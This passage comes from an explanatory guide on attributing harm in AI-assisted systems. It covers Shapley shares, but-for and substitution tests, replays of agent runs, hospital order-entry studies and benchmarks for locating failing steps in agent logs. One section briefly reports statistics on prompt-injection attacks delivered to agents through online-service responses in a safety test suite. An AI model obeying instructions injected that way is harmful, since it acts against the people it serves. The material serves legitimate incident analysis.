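The zero assumes that every clinician heeds the assistant's query, which is optimistic. With all three faults present, 40 of the 100 patients come to harm. Repairing one fault and leaving the other two would have these effects:

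- Repairing the model removes 0.40 − 0 = 0.40.
- Repairing the interface removes 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30.
- Repairing the workflow removes 0.40 − 0.08 = 0.32.

The three reductions add up to 1.02, although there was only 0.40 of harm to remove. As percentages of that harm, they are 100%, 75% and 80%, or 255% in total. The total exceeds 100% because many patients could have been saved by any one of several repairs, and the sum counts them once for each. "The percentage caused by the interface" therefore has no single meaning unless we specify which other parts stay broken.

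Epidemiologists have long known that when causes act together, the shares attributed to them can add up to more than 100%. *The causal pie model* gives an example from the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman, in which a lamp needs a bulb, a wire, a switch, a power grid and a power source. Each is 100% responsible for the light, so the total is 500%. Totals also exceed 100% in real data. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* cites estimates that smoking accounts for 39.1% of deaths from oesophageal cancer, alcohol for 31.8%, a diet low in fruit for 19.0%, high body mass index for 18.6% and chewing tobacco for 7.3%. These add up to 115.8%, without counting any other cause.

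It is therefore a mistake to subtract one party's percentage from 100 and assign the rest to another. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* describes a similar inference about breast cancer. Because the major risk factors were estimated to account for about 25% of the disease, people concluded that the other 75% was not understood. In the methotrexate example, a vendor might show that the workflow accounted for 80% of the harm and conclude that the interface accounted for at most 20%, even though repairing the interface alone would have removed 75%.

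### Shares that add up

Sometimes people need shares that add up to the whole, for instance to split a bill. The best-known method comes from Lloyd Shapley, who worked out in 1953 how to divide a group's gains among its members. Applied to faults, it imagines repairing them one at a time, credits each repair with the harm it removes at that point, and averages over every possible order:

share of a fault = average, over all repair orders, of (harm just before its repair − harm just after)

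Three faults can be repaired in six orders.

| Order of repair | Model | Interface | Workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, interface, workflow | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Model, workflow, interface | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Interface, model, workflow | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Interface, workflow, model | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Workflow, model, interface | 0.08 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Workflow, interface, model | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
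| **Average** | **0.17** | **0.11** | **0.12** |

Each row adds up to 0.40, so the averages do too. *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* (Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell, 2020) describes the same averaging for disease risk factors.

*Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) sets out the attractive properties of Shapley's method for risks created by several AI agents. The shares add up to the total risk, two factors that contribute equally in every combination get equal shares, and a factor that never affects the risk gets nothing. Together with a condition on how shares from separate problems combine, these properties allow only one way to divide the total. Other measures of responsibility can still be reasonable. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), which concerns how much each item in a database contributes to a query's answer, argues that there is no single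 valid measure and that Shapley's conditions can't establish otherwise.

The shares also depend on which faults the investigator lists. The calculation above treats the old clinic's mistake as a fixed background condition. If the investigator counts it as a fourth fault, without which nobody would have been harmed, the same method gives about 0.117 each to the record and the model, 0.087 to the workflow and 0.080 to the interface. The model's share falls by almost a third, although its behaviour and its effect on patients are unchanged. A party to a dispute could reduce its share by naming more contributors.

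Another assumption is that the investigator knows the chance of harm for every combination, including ones that never occurred. Ferguson and colleagues warn that removing one risk factor can change another. A better diet, for example, may both lower blood pressure and prevent disease directly. Similarly, a screen that showed the source of each dose might prompt clinicians to check more carefully, so repairing the interface could also change the workflow. The estimates would have to include that effect.

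Even with perfect estimates, Shapley shares are a poor guide to what to repair, because each share is an average over six orders of repair, most of which nobody would consider. A clinic that can't change the model might repair both the interface, with the vendor's help, and the workflow. That would leave only the model fault and reduce the chance of harm by 0.38, from 0.40 to 0.02. The Shapley shares for those two parts add up to only 0.23, and the reductions from repairing each part alone add up to 0.62. To predict the effect of a repair plan, the clinic should compare the chance of harm with and without it, and then consider the cost.

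### Different from what?

We have to decide what a repaired part would look like before we can calculate what the repair would have achieved. The encyclopedia illustrates this problem with the life preserver example, where the test removes the defendant's act of destroying the life preserver without specifying what replaces that act. The life preserver might have hung ready on deck, or the heavy seas might have destroyed it anyway.

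The choice of standard can determine the finding. The table below keeps the model and workflow faults and changes only the standard for the interface. The figures are again invented.

| Standard for the interface | What the screen would have done | Chance of harm | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor's specification, which did not mention sources | Hidden the source, as it did | 0.40 | 0 |
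| Ordinary practice, if most rival products show sources | Shown where "daily" came from | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| The best available design | Refused a daily order without a cancer-related reason | 0.01 | 0.39 |

All three rows describe the same screen and the same patient. The vendor will prefer the first row and the clinic the last. A specification is a sensible standard for judging whether the vendor delivered what it promised, but a bad design can meet a bad specification. Ordinary practice has the same weakness if the whole industry is careless. Comparing the screen with the best available design reveals the most ways to prevent the failure, but almost any product will fall short of that design, so it is a harsh standard for judging fault.

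Epidemiology generally uses a demanding baseline. *Global burden of 87 risk factors in 204 countries and territories, 1990–2019* compares people's actual exposure to each risk factor with the exposure level that carries the least risk. This shows how much disease is avoidable in principle, whether or not anyone could have been expected to avoid it.

Halpern's 2014 paper builds the standard into the definition of cause by ranking some situations as more "normal" than others. A seat belt that breaks in a fatal crash could count as a cause of the death if it was weaker than the law required. If it met the legal standard, the cause is the violence of the crash. The ranking also excludes irrelevant omissions. When a hospital doctor forgets to treat a patient, 99 colleagues have also failed to treat that patient, but nobody had assigned them to. Halpern concedes that this gives the analyst a lot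 of freedom, since a suitable choice of what is normal can make any claim of causation false.

Investigators have to choose a standard for judging each part, but they can state it next to each finding and apply the same kind of standard to every part. If they compare the assistant with an ideal assistant and the clinician with an ordinary, busy clinician, they will tend to blame the model, and if they do the reverse, they will tend to blame the clinician.

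### A but-for test on workplace incidents

*The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, a large study, shows how much the standard matters. The researchers took 1,256 incidents from the AI Incident Database, which relies mainly on news reports. They used the language model GPT-5 to find those that happened at work and match them to particular tasks, such as legal research, which left 214. They also surveyed 202 workers and 197 developers about the traits an AI system should have for each task, using 12 pairs of opposites such as "practical" and "imaginative".

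For each trait, GPT-5 answered two questions about the incident: whether the AI had shown the trait when the worker needed the opposite (labelled "sufficient"), and whether the incident would still have occurred without the trait (labelled "necessary"). A mismatch counted as a cause if it was present, the incident would not have occurred without it, and the surveyed workers had preferred the opposite trait. By this rule, mismatches caused 179 of the 214 incidents, or 84%.

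The labels are misleading because the "necessary" question is a but-for test, while the "sufficient" question only tests whether a mismatch was present, and a mismatch can be present without being enough to cause harm. The results also overlap because 145 of the incidents had two or more mismatches. Among the tasks with a mismatch, the AI was "basic" when workers wanted "precise" in 58.8%, "simple" when they wanted "insightful" in 26.9%, and "general" when they wanted "personalised" in 24.1%, and these three figures alone add up to more than 100%.

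To validate the labels, two researchers reviewed GPT-5's answers for 100 incidents and marked whether they agreed with each one. The kappa between the two researchers was 0.87, and the kappa between their agreed answers and GPT-5's was 0.90. They saw GPT-5's answers before judging, which probably raised the agreement. More importantly, they and GPT-5 relied on the same descriptions and news reports, so they could agree and still be wrong. The researchers acknowledge that their method can't establish causation the way a controlled experiment would.

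The 84% also reflects a demanding baseline. The survey defined the opposite of "basic" as "highly skilled and precise", and few of the mistakes would have happened with an AI that met that standard. The study had no matching question about the worker. In one of its cases, a South African legal team included invented case law from an AI tool in an urgent court filing. A more "practical" tool might have prevented this, but a lawyer who looked up the cases would have prevented it too. The researchers say that their definition does not rule out other contributing factors. A missing human check could therefore have been necessary in just as many incidents as the mismatch.

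They then attributed 74% of the mismatched tasks to developers, though the published counts, 293 of 378, give 78%. They put a task in this group if the surveyed developers preferred a trait that workers did not want. But the survey recruited developers in general, and the study had no design records for most of the products. A preference for speed among 197 developers makes it more plausible that somebody designed a particular hiring tool to be too fast, but only that tool's specification and change history could show whether anybody did.

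## Replaying an incident with one part changed

GPT-5 answered its but-for questions by reading descriptions of incidents. When a failure involves software, investigators can sometimes rerun it and see what happens. A *replay* runs an incident's recorded inputs through the system again. A *substitution test* repeats the incident's conditions with one part changed and the others held fixed.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that a claim that something earlier in an agent's history caused its failure should be tested by replaying the run with that part changed. They show that counting successful attacks in finished transcripts can mislead. In ActBench, a collection of safety tests for agents, 84.9% of the successful attacks reached the agent through a response from an online service, but 84.6% of all the tests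 they could classify delivered the attack that way. After adjustment, the odds ratio was 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data don't show that attacks delivered this way are more or less dangerous than the others.

### The procedure

In the methotrexate case, the investigator would first define the failure, for instance as a draft that says "daily" without questioning it. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) prefers fixed rules for this step because a language model grading the outputs makes its own mistakes. The investigator would then run the complete recorded input many times unchanged to learn how often the failure happens, and repeat the runs with a single change.

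| What changes | What stays the same | What fewer failures would show |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The complete input | Another model could have avoided the error with the same information |
| The standing instructions or retrieved documents | The model and the user's request | The product could have prevented the bad draft |
| The screen | The draft, and the clinician's task and time | The product could have helped the clinician catch the bad draft |
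| The clinician's time, task or checks | The draft and the screen | The clinic could have caught the bad draft |

The tests in the first two rows need only software, while those in the last two need people, which makes them slower and harder to interpret. All four tests could succeed, because several faults may each have been necessary for the incident. A vendor therefore can't rule out its screen as a cause by showing that a better model would have flagged the dose.

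A failed substitution is harder to interpret. If five other models also copy "daily" without comment, the record may have been so plausible that no model would flag it, or all six may share a weakness. A substitute may also do badly because the product was tuned for a different model. Anthropic writes that each of its models behaves slightly differently, and that it adjusts Claude Code for each one before release.

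### Comparing with unchanged runs

It is tempting to change one thing, see the failure disappear and declare the cause found. *ReplayRCA* (2026), a protocol for testing explanations of agent failures, guards against this with a "placebo". It replays the agent's recorded actions up to a chosen step and checks that every observation matches the original exactly. It then replaces the next action and lets the agent continue. Alongside this, it repeats the agent's own original action at the same step and lets the agent continue from there with fresh randomness. The score for the change is the difference:

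effect = success rate with the changed action − success rate with the original action

Suppose the methotrexate assistant produces the bad draft in 60 of 200 unchanged runs, and in 6 of 200 runs with an added instruction to query doubtful doses. The instruction reduces the failure rate by 27 percentage points, from 30% to 3%. An investigator who skipped the unchanged runs would see one failure in the original incident and a 97% success rate afterwards, and would greatly overestimate the instruction's effect because they wouldn't know that the assistant succeeds in 70% of runs without it.

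Agents are also harder to replay because their steps depend on one another. If the assistant introduced "daily" in its summary of the old records, it will repeat the word in every replay of the later refill request. The error may appear only occasionally if the replay starts earlier, so that the assistant has to write the summary again.

Shah's method resamples the agent's decision at each step and lets the rest of the run follow. Resampling an early, irrelevant step also resamples every later one, which makes the early step seem to matter. Shah therefore looks for the last step at which a new decision still changes the outcome. In this example that would be the summary, because the mistake is already in the assistant's input when it drafts the refill. Shah has tested the method only on small artificial cases with a planted cause. It found the planted step, but real incidents are messier.

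### How many runs a rare failure needs

If a failure occurs in a fraction *p* of runs, and each run is independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance, the investigator needs

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

| Failure rate | Runs needed for a 95% chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |

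By the same arithmetic, if 300 replays produce no failures, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%. That rate could mean many failures across the refills the vendor's customers process in a month.

Comparing two versions takes more runs than spotting one failure. The investigator needs about 280 runs of each version to detect a fall in the failure rate from 5% to 1%, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing a real difference. Detecting a fall from 5% to 2.5% takes about 900 runs of each. A vendor could do that many runs for a short drafting task, but perhaps not for an agent that works for hours on each run.

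### Whether the replay repeats the incident

More runs don't help if they all differ from the incident in the same way. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved the state of a test environment at 24 points, restored the copies and let a fixed program continue in place of an AI model. They made some tool calls fail at random. The copies had identical digital fingerprints, but they behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state left out the position in the stream of random numbers that decided which calls failed. Once they saved and restored that position too, all 24 matched the original at both failure rates.

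Worse, the faulty copies agreed with one another in every case, so an investigator who checked only whether the replays were consistent would have trusted them. Suppose the methotrexate assistant's dose check had timed out in the original incident but succeeded in every replay. The assistant might then flag the dose every time, and the investigator could conclude that the clinician had typed "daily" over a correct draft.

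How faithful a replay looks also depends on what the investigator compares. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, replayed 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a set of simulated apps, by rerunning the agent's recorded code without calling a model. They did this once with the declared settings and once with the random-number generator reset before every step.

| What had to match | Declared settings | Randomness reset at each step |
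|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and test verdict | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
| Database changes and test verdict | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| Test verdict only | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

Most of the gap in the first row was trivial. In 25 of the 29 rejected replays, the first mismatch was in text about when a login token would expire. Such differences matter more when a model is running, because an agent that reads slightly different text may act differently. One run passed the strictest of these checks under both methods, even though the two reconstructions held different login credentials. When the researchers added the same short program to the end of each, the program changed a playlist in one and was refused in the other.

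Replays of commercial models are rarely exact. Shah notes that hosted models vary even at temperature 0, the setting that should remove deliberate randomness, because of rounding in the arithmetic and the way servers group requests. A single local model with a fixed seed replayed exactly in Shah's tests. With a hosted model, an investigator has to compare failure rates across many runs instead, and should report how often the unchanged replays matched the original.

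Tools are another obstacle, since a replay shouldn't send real prescriptions. Shah's demonstrations used simulated tools. Someone investigating a clinical assistant could instead reuse the recorded tool responses, but those cover only the original model's queries. If a substitute model queries the pharmacy system for the usual methotrexate schedule, the recording may not contain a response, and someone would have to make one up.

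### When the model seems to have got worse

Even developers, who have access that outsiders lack, find replays difficult. In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude reported worse and less consistent answers. Anthropic investigated and, according to its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), had identified the causes by 12 September and declared the incident over five days later. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* lists three separate faults: some requests went to the wrong servers, some outputs contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses more often than it should have.

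According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the misrouting affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. If the system had routed each request independently, a user who repeated a bad request five times in that hour would have had about a 42% chance of missing the faulty servers every time. After the fix, replaying the request would not have reproduced the problem. InfoQ also reports that the service ran on three hardware platforms, so a clean result on one was weak evidence about the other two.

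Serving faults fit awkwardly into a division between model, interface and workflow. From outside, they look like model failures, because the complete input goes in and a bad answer comes out. The developer can tell the two apart by running the same trained model on a healthy server. If the answers improve, the training was not at fault, and retraining would have wasted money. An investigator should probably record a serving fault separately, for the developer to repair.

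The decline in Claude Code in the spring of 2026 came instead from the three product changes described at the start. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but at first could not reproduce the problems in its own use or its standard tests. The changes affected different users on different dates, so together they looked like a general decline. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to reproduce the bug that discarded the model's earlier reasoning. One ran only on internal servers. The other changed how the product displayed the model's reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. The bug occurred only in idle sessions, and Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm it.

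Anthropic found the harmful instruction through a substitution test. It removed lines from the standing instructions to see what each one did, and ran a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed the 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Because both models declined under the same instruction, the drop is less likely to come from a quirk of one model. Weeks of testing before release had shown no decline, so the result depended on which evaluations the company ran.

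Anthropic writes that the instruction caused the damage "in combination with other prompt changes", so removing it from a different set of instructions might have had a different effect. The company also doesn't give the number of runs or a margin of error, and a small drop in one of many evaluations may occur by chance. Still, removing the line had almost no downside, so Anthropic didn't need much certainty to justify it.

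The bug had passed human and automated code review, so Anthropic also reran its automated reviewer on the faulty changes, this time with the related code as context. Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not. This suggests that a newer model in the same role might have stopped the error. Whether to change the reviewer's model or its input depends on whether Opus 4.7 would also have found the bug without the extra code.

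### Reproducing prescribing errors

A team of American pharmacists and doctors tried to reproduce reported prescribing errors in working hospital software. Between 2003 and 2010, hospitals sent a national database 63,040 reports that named computerised ordering as a contributing cause. The team read 10,060 of them and could determine the software's role in only half. It then turned the recurring problems into 21 test scenarios, including wrong units, large overdoses, allergies and wrong frequencies. Doctors and other typical users entered these scenarios for test patients in 13 ordering systems at 16 sites.

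The systems accepted 298 of 375 erroneous orders (79.5%). They accepted 100 without any difficulty, and for another 101 the user needed only a minor workaround and saw no warning. Specific warnings appeared for about a quarter of the orders, and most were easy to ignore or override. The software gave no specific warning about a thousandfold overdose of a thyroid drug in more than a third of attempts.

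Entering the same order in different systems is a substitution test of the interface. If one hospital's software blocks an overdose and another's accepts it, the design or configuration matters, whatever the doctor did. The team found large differences even between hospitals that used the same system. At one site no warnings appeared because somebody had turned off every alert for an upgrade several months earlier, and they stayed off until the test revealed the problem. An investigator who had only examined the vendor's product or only interviewed the doctors would have missed this.

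The team had told the testers to go ahead with orders they knew were wrong, so the results show what the software would let through, but not how often a doctor would make such a mistake or notice it in time. Reproducing an error also doesn't prove that the original happened the same way, and the systems are more than a decade old. The method would still transfer easily to an AI assistant. A clinic could give the assistant a test patient whose record lists daily methotrexate and see how far the order gets.

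A smaller test in New Zealand kept the software fixed and varied the order of work. Ten testers ran 16 of these scenarios in a training version of one hospital system and rated how hard each was to enter, from 1 (easy) to 5 (impossible). When a scenario involved two prescriptions, some testers entered them one after the other and others entered them together. The choice significantly changed the protection in only one scenario, a duplicate order for the blood thinner enoxaparin, where the median rating fell from 3 to 1 when testers entered both at once. With so few testers, the test could have missed smaller effects. But the enoxaparin result shows that a change in routine can make a safeguard fail even when the software stays the same.

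### Why people can't be replayed

An investigator can reset a computer to the moment before an error, but not a clinician, who will remember the case and know that it is under scrutiny. In *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* (2025), clinicians diagnosed 110 rare-disease cases on their own, then reviewed the same cases two weeks later with the model's reasoning and suggestions. Keeping the people and cases the same removes a lot of variation. But every group had the model's help the second time, so any improvement could have come partly from two weeks of thought or a second look. A control group that reviewed the cases again without help would have allowed the investigators to separate these effects from the model's.

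The alternative is to give different people different versions at random. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) lists the common comparisons: physicians against a model, physicians with a model against physicians without one, and a model alone against a model with physicians. The last is the most useful for attribution. If a model gives the right answer alone but physicians who use it often don't, a better model may not help much, and the investigator should look at what the users typed, what they saw on the screen and what they did with it. To separate those three possibilities, researchers have to vary the screen or the procedure while everyone uses the same model.

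*Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) compares two procedures for giving physicians an AI agent's advice. In the serial version, physicians made a diagnosis before reviewing the agent's suggestions, while in the concurrent version they worked with the agent from the beginning. Junior specialists in the serial version corrected 35.4% to 47.2% of their wrong initial diagnoses after seeing the advice, but they also sometimes gave up a correct diagnosis for a wrong suggestion.

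Apart from its effect on accuracy, the serial version helps investigators because the physician commits to an answer first, so the record shows whether the advice corrected a mistake or introduced one. When a physician works with the agent from the start, nobody knows what that physician would have decided alone. People also influence the model. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports that what clinicians tell a model can steer its recommendations in either direction. A change in workflow can therefore alter what the model receives, even if the investigator meant to hold the model's part fixed.

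Many studies compare whole products, which helps buyers choose between them but doesn't show investigators which part caused a result. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) tested eight physicians, a clinical system called Doctorina and four general models on simulated consultations in Polish. The researchers state that they measured each complete implementation, including its model, instructions and presentation. If Doctorina did better than a general model, any of those could be the reason. Running Doctorina again with a different model would help to separate the model's effect from the effects of the other parts.

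For the methotrexate case, a vendor could randomly show clinicians the draft with or without its source. If half would sign the bad draft without the source and a quarter would sign it with the source, a reliable test would need about 55 clinicians in each group. Few clinics have enough clinicians to run this test alone. The vendor could run it across the many clinics it serves, but it also has an interest in the result.

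### Pittsburgh and Seattle

The primer on evaluation methods also describes a trade-off in choosing what to measure. Narrow outcomes, such as whether a clinician signed a bad draft, are easier to trace to the AI system. Deaths matter more but have many other causes. The experience of two children's hospitals that introduced the same ordering software in the 2000s shows how hard it is to attribute a change in deaths to the software.

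In October 2002, Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh introduced a commercial system from Cerner over six days. Han, Carcillo and colleagues (2005), in *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation*, studied children transferred there from other hospitals. In the 13 months before the change, 39 of 1,394 died (2.80%). In the five months after it, 36 of 548 died (6.57%). After adjustment for other factors, the odds of death were 3.28 times as high (95% interval 1.94 to 5.55).

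*Computerized Provider Order Entry Implementation* (Del Beccaro, Jeffries and colleagues, 2006) found no such increase in Seattle. It compared the 13 months before the change with the 13 months after in a children's intensive care unit, where mortality went from 4.22% to 3.46%, a difference that could easily be chance. Among transferred children, the group closest to Pittsburgh's, mortality fell from 9.6% to 6.29%. That group had only 284 children, and the rates imply about 22 deaths, so this result can't rule out much on its own.

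The pair looks like a substitution test in which the software stayed the same and the hospital changed. On that reading, the software alone wasn't enough to cause the deaths, and the cause was how Pittsburgh used it. There is good evidence for something like this. The Hospitalist's *Code Pink* (2006) summarises the delays that Han and colleagues described. Staff could not enter orders before a child arrived, because the child was not yet registered. Doctors lacked working order sets, the ready-made groups of orders for common situations. A nurse had to activate each order and the pharmacy had to process it before the drug was available. Such delays could plausibly be fatal for a child who needs a drug within minutes.

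But the software was only one of several things that changed at once. In a letter to the journal, Schneider, Spooner and colleagues (2006), in *Perceived Increase in Mortality After Process and Policy Changes*, list four others:

- staff could not communicate orders until the patient was present and registered
- the hospital moved drug dispensing from a satellite pharmacy to a central one
- doctors and nurses were further apart while doctors wrote orders
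- staff roles changed throughout the hospital to support the new system

Some of these changes resulted from the software or from how the hospital chose to use it. Others, such as the pharmacy change, could have happened without it. The before-and-after figures combine the effects of all of them, and there was no later period without the system to show whether mortality would have fallen again. Anthropic could reverse its prompt change after four days, but a hospital can't easily remove a system like this.

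The Hospitalist quotes the Pittsburgh researchers as saying that their design "precludes any statements regarding cause and effect". They had followed patients for only five months, from October to March, when the mix of illnesses might differ from the rest of the year. A comparison with the same five months a year earlier still showed the increase, which makes season a weaker explanation. They also cited an earlier study at their own hospital in which harm from drugs had fallen after the system arrived. Both findings could be true if the software prevented dosing errors but also slowed urgent treatment.

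Seattle was not an independent repeat either. AHRQ PSNet's *Computerized provider order entry implementation* (2011) explains that leaders of the two hospitals worked together on Pittsburgh's problems before Seattle began. The Seattle hospital then used standardised order sets, kept a way to obtain drugs outside the system in emergencies, and told doctors and nurses to keep talking face to face. The order sets changed the interface, and the other two measures changed the workflow. If these measures saved lives, we can't tell from the figures which of them did.

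The speed of Pittsburgh's six-day rollout, another popular explanation, is unlikely on its own to account for what went wrong. Today's Hospitalist reports that a children's hospital at Stanford introduced computerised ordering all at once in November 2007, and that mortality fell by 20%. However, Stanford started five years after Pittsburgh and could learn from its problems.

Ammenwerth, Talmon and colleagues (2006), in *Impact of CPOE on mortality rates*, asked seven experts from the United States and Europe to comment on the two original studies. They concluded that the studies were "almost non-comparable" because they differed in design and implementation, and that the results of such systems often depend more on the organisation than on the technology. Pittsburgh's result is unusual. The systematic review *Effect of electronic records on mortality among patients* found 54 relevant studies.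 Two reported a significant increase in deaths, 23 a significant decrease and 29 no significant effect.

The safest reading is that hospitals could introduce this software without raising mortality, but that the way Pittsburgh introduced it was probably dangerous for the sickest children. It remains unknown which of Pittsburgh's changes caused the harm. To find out, a hospital could have introduced the software one unit at a time, in random order, without moving the pharmacy.

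## Using language models to find the failing step

A replay can test a suspected step, but finding a step to suspect usually means reading a long log. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) needed three experts and about 84 hours to label 184 failed runs. They also tested *automated failure attribution*, in which a language model reads the log of a failed run and names the component responsible and the step at which that component made the decisive mistake.

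The Who&When benchmark uses multi-agent systems, in which language models with different roles, such as planning or web search, pass messages to one another. The failing component is one of these roles, so naming it doesn't directly attribute the failure to the model, the interface or the workflow. In at least 126 of the runs, every agent used GPT-4o. A developer can use an answer such as "the web searcher, at step 12" to decide where to look, but the fault could still lie in the model, its instructions or the search tool.

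### How the reference answer is made

In Who&When, a mistake is decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, and the reference answer is the earliest such mistake. This is a but-for test, which the experts applied by reading, without rerunning anything. The definition also assumes that the later steps adjust and go right, though a real agent might avoid the first mistake and then make another.

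Other benchmarks use different rules. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for the earliest point at which failure became inevitable. If a later component was supposed to catch the mistake and missed it, the failure is attributed to that component. Suppose the methotrexate assistant wrongly wrote "daily" in its summary of the old records, and a separate checking agent approved the refill. The failing step would be the check under this rule, rather than the summary as under Who&When's.

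People also disagree when they follow the same rule. In *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), computer science students labelled failed runs that averaged 156 steps. When two of them labelled the same run, they chose the same component 66.1% of the time and the same step 40.3% of the time. In 38.1% of the pairs, their steps were more than 20 apart. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim and colleagues, 2026) let three experts mark as many faulty steps as they liked. Of the steps that anyone marked, only 16.2% were marked by all three experts, and 56.1% were marked by just one. One reason is that the experts had different ideas of how the agents should have tackled the task. An expert who thinks the agents should have searched the web first will see an attempt to write code as a mistake, even if another expert finds it reasonable.

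Published labels usually don't show how unsure the annotators were. The Who&When experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own annotations and discussed those until everyone agreed. A tool that gives the answer one expert first preferred may therefore be marked wrong. *ReCast* (2026) takes most of its labels from language models. It had three models vote on 1,496 failed runs, accepted the majority answer for 1,112 and sent the other 384 to people. A high score against such labels partly means that a tool agrees with other models.

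Labels for coding agents may be more reliable. Two annotators for *TrajAudit* (2026) agreed on the decisive step with a kappa of 0.78, then tested their labels by replacing that step with a corrected one. As the paper acknowledges, a successful replacement shows that the step was on a path to the failure, but not that it was the only cause.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) classifies failures by kind. Its taxonomy, MAST, has 14 failure modes in three groups: system design, misalignment between agents, and checking of the result. A developer can use MAST to learn that agents often skip their checks, but not to find where in a run the error began. Experts reached a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.88 after repeatedly refining the definitions. A language model then matched the experts' labels with 94% accuracy and a kappa of 0.77. Kappa is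 probably lower than accuracy because most modes are absent from most logs, so labels would often match by chance.

### How accurate the tools are

On Who&When, GPT-4o found the right agent most often when it was given the whole log at once (53.5% of runs), and the right step most often when it was given one step at a time (14.2%).

Newer models do much better. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked several of them directly to find the failing step. The best accuracy was 52.4% on short runs (nine steps on average) and 39.3% on long ones (29 steps on average). The percentages imply that they used only 63 short and 28 long runs, so the ranking of the models means little. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports 72.3% accuracy in identifying the responsible agent and 50.0% in identifying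 the step, using a method that first filters out irrelevant parts of the log.

| Source | Test | Right component | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Yin and colleagues | Who&When, GPT-4o | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Who&When, short runs, best newer models | 66.7% | 52.4% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Who&When, long runs, best newer models | 82.1% | 39.3% |
| Chen and colleagues | 220 runs with full logs and reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |
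| *LongRCA Bench* | 1,140 runs averaging 156 steps | 51.1% | 24.1% |

Results on short logs may not carry over to long ones. *FALAT* (2026), a method that traces which steps depended on which, reports a step accuracy of 46.0% on Who&When's short runs and 29.1% on its long ones. With a different underlying model, it found the right step in only 2.8% of the runs in *LongRCA Bench*. Those runs also involve different tasks, so length may not be the only reason for the lower score. The best method on *LongRCA Bench* found the right component 51.1% of the time, but always naming the component most often at fault in each type of task would have scored 40.3%.

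In and colleagues argue that models are better at finding the failing step than their low scores suggest, because benchmarks mark reasonable answers wrong. This probably explains some of the low scores. But the students chose the same step as each other 40.3% of the time, while the best tool matched the final label 24.1% of the time. The comparison is rough, because experts settled the final labels, but it suggests that the tools also make many mistakes of their own.

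Some of those mistakes come from incomplete logs. Who&When recorded what each agent wrote but not the full input it received, and Chen and colleagues judge that at least 21% of its failures can't be reliably attributed from such logs. In their tests, one method found the failing step 17% of the time from outputs alone and 30% of the time when it also had the inputs and system details. Letting the method rerun the system from a suspected step raised that only to 33%. An organisation that wants better attributions should probably improve its logging before adding reruns.

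The labels can also miss faults in the surrounding software. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, searched the text of the Who&When logs and found that in 26 of the 58 long runs, the model provider's content filter had stopped the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software had then issued a final answer that no agent wrote. For 21 of 25 such runs, the experts had blamed an agent other than the coordinating one. An earlier mistake may already have doomed some of these runs, but the benchmark gave the experts no way to record the crash, so a tool that correctly reported it would have lost marks.

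### AgentEval and the cost of looking further back

*AgentEval* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) represents each run as a graph, with an arrow from each step to the steps that used its output. GPT-4o scores every step from 1 to 5. If a step scores below a threshold, usually 3, the method checks the steps that fed directly into it. If any of those also scored below the threshold, the method treats the failure as inherited from the lowest-scoring one. Otherwise it marks the step itself as a root cause.

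The judge scores most steps against the input they received, not the user's original request. If the methotrexate assistant introduced "daily" in its summary and later copied it into the draft, the summary should get the low score.

In 150 cases from customer service, data analysis and document processing, the method's answer matched the root cause identified by people 72% of the time. Without the graph, the same judge's answer matched 38% of the time. Human annotators agreed with one another 81% of the time, so the method came fairly close to the limit set by its labels. It scored lower on public tests of other agents, at 52% to 61%.

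Of the 28% of attributions that were wrong, 72% were within one step of the true cause. These near misses are useful to an engineer who will read the neighbouring steps anyway, but the runs averaged only four to six steps. Neighbouring steps can also belong to different parts of the system. If a dose check times out and the model still drafts the refill, the two events are one step apart, but the vendor would fix the first and the developer the second.

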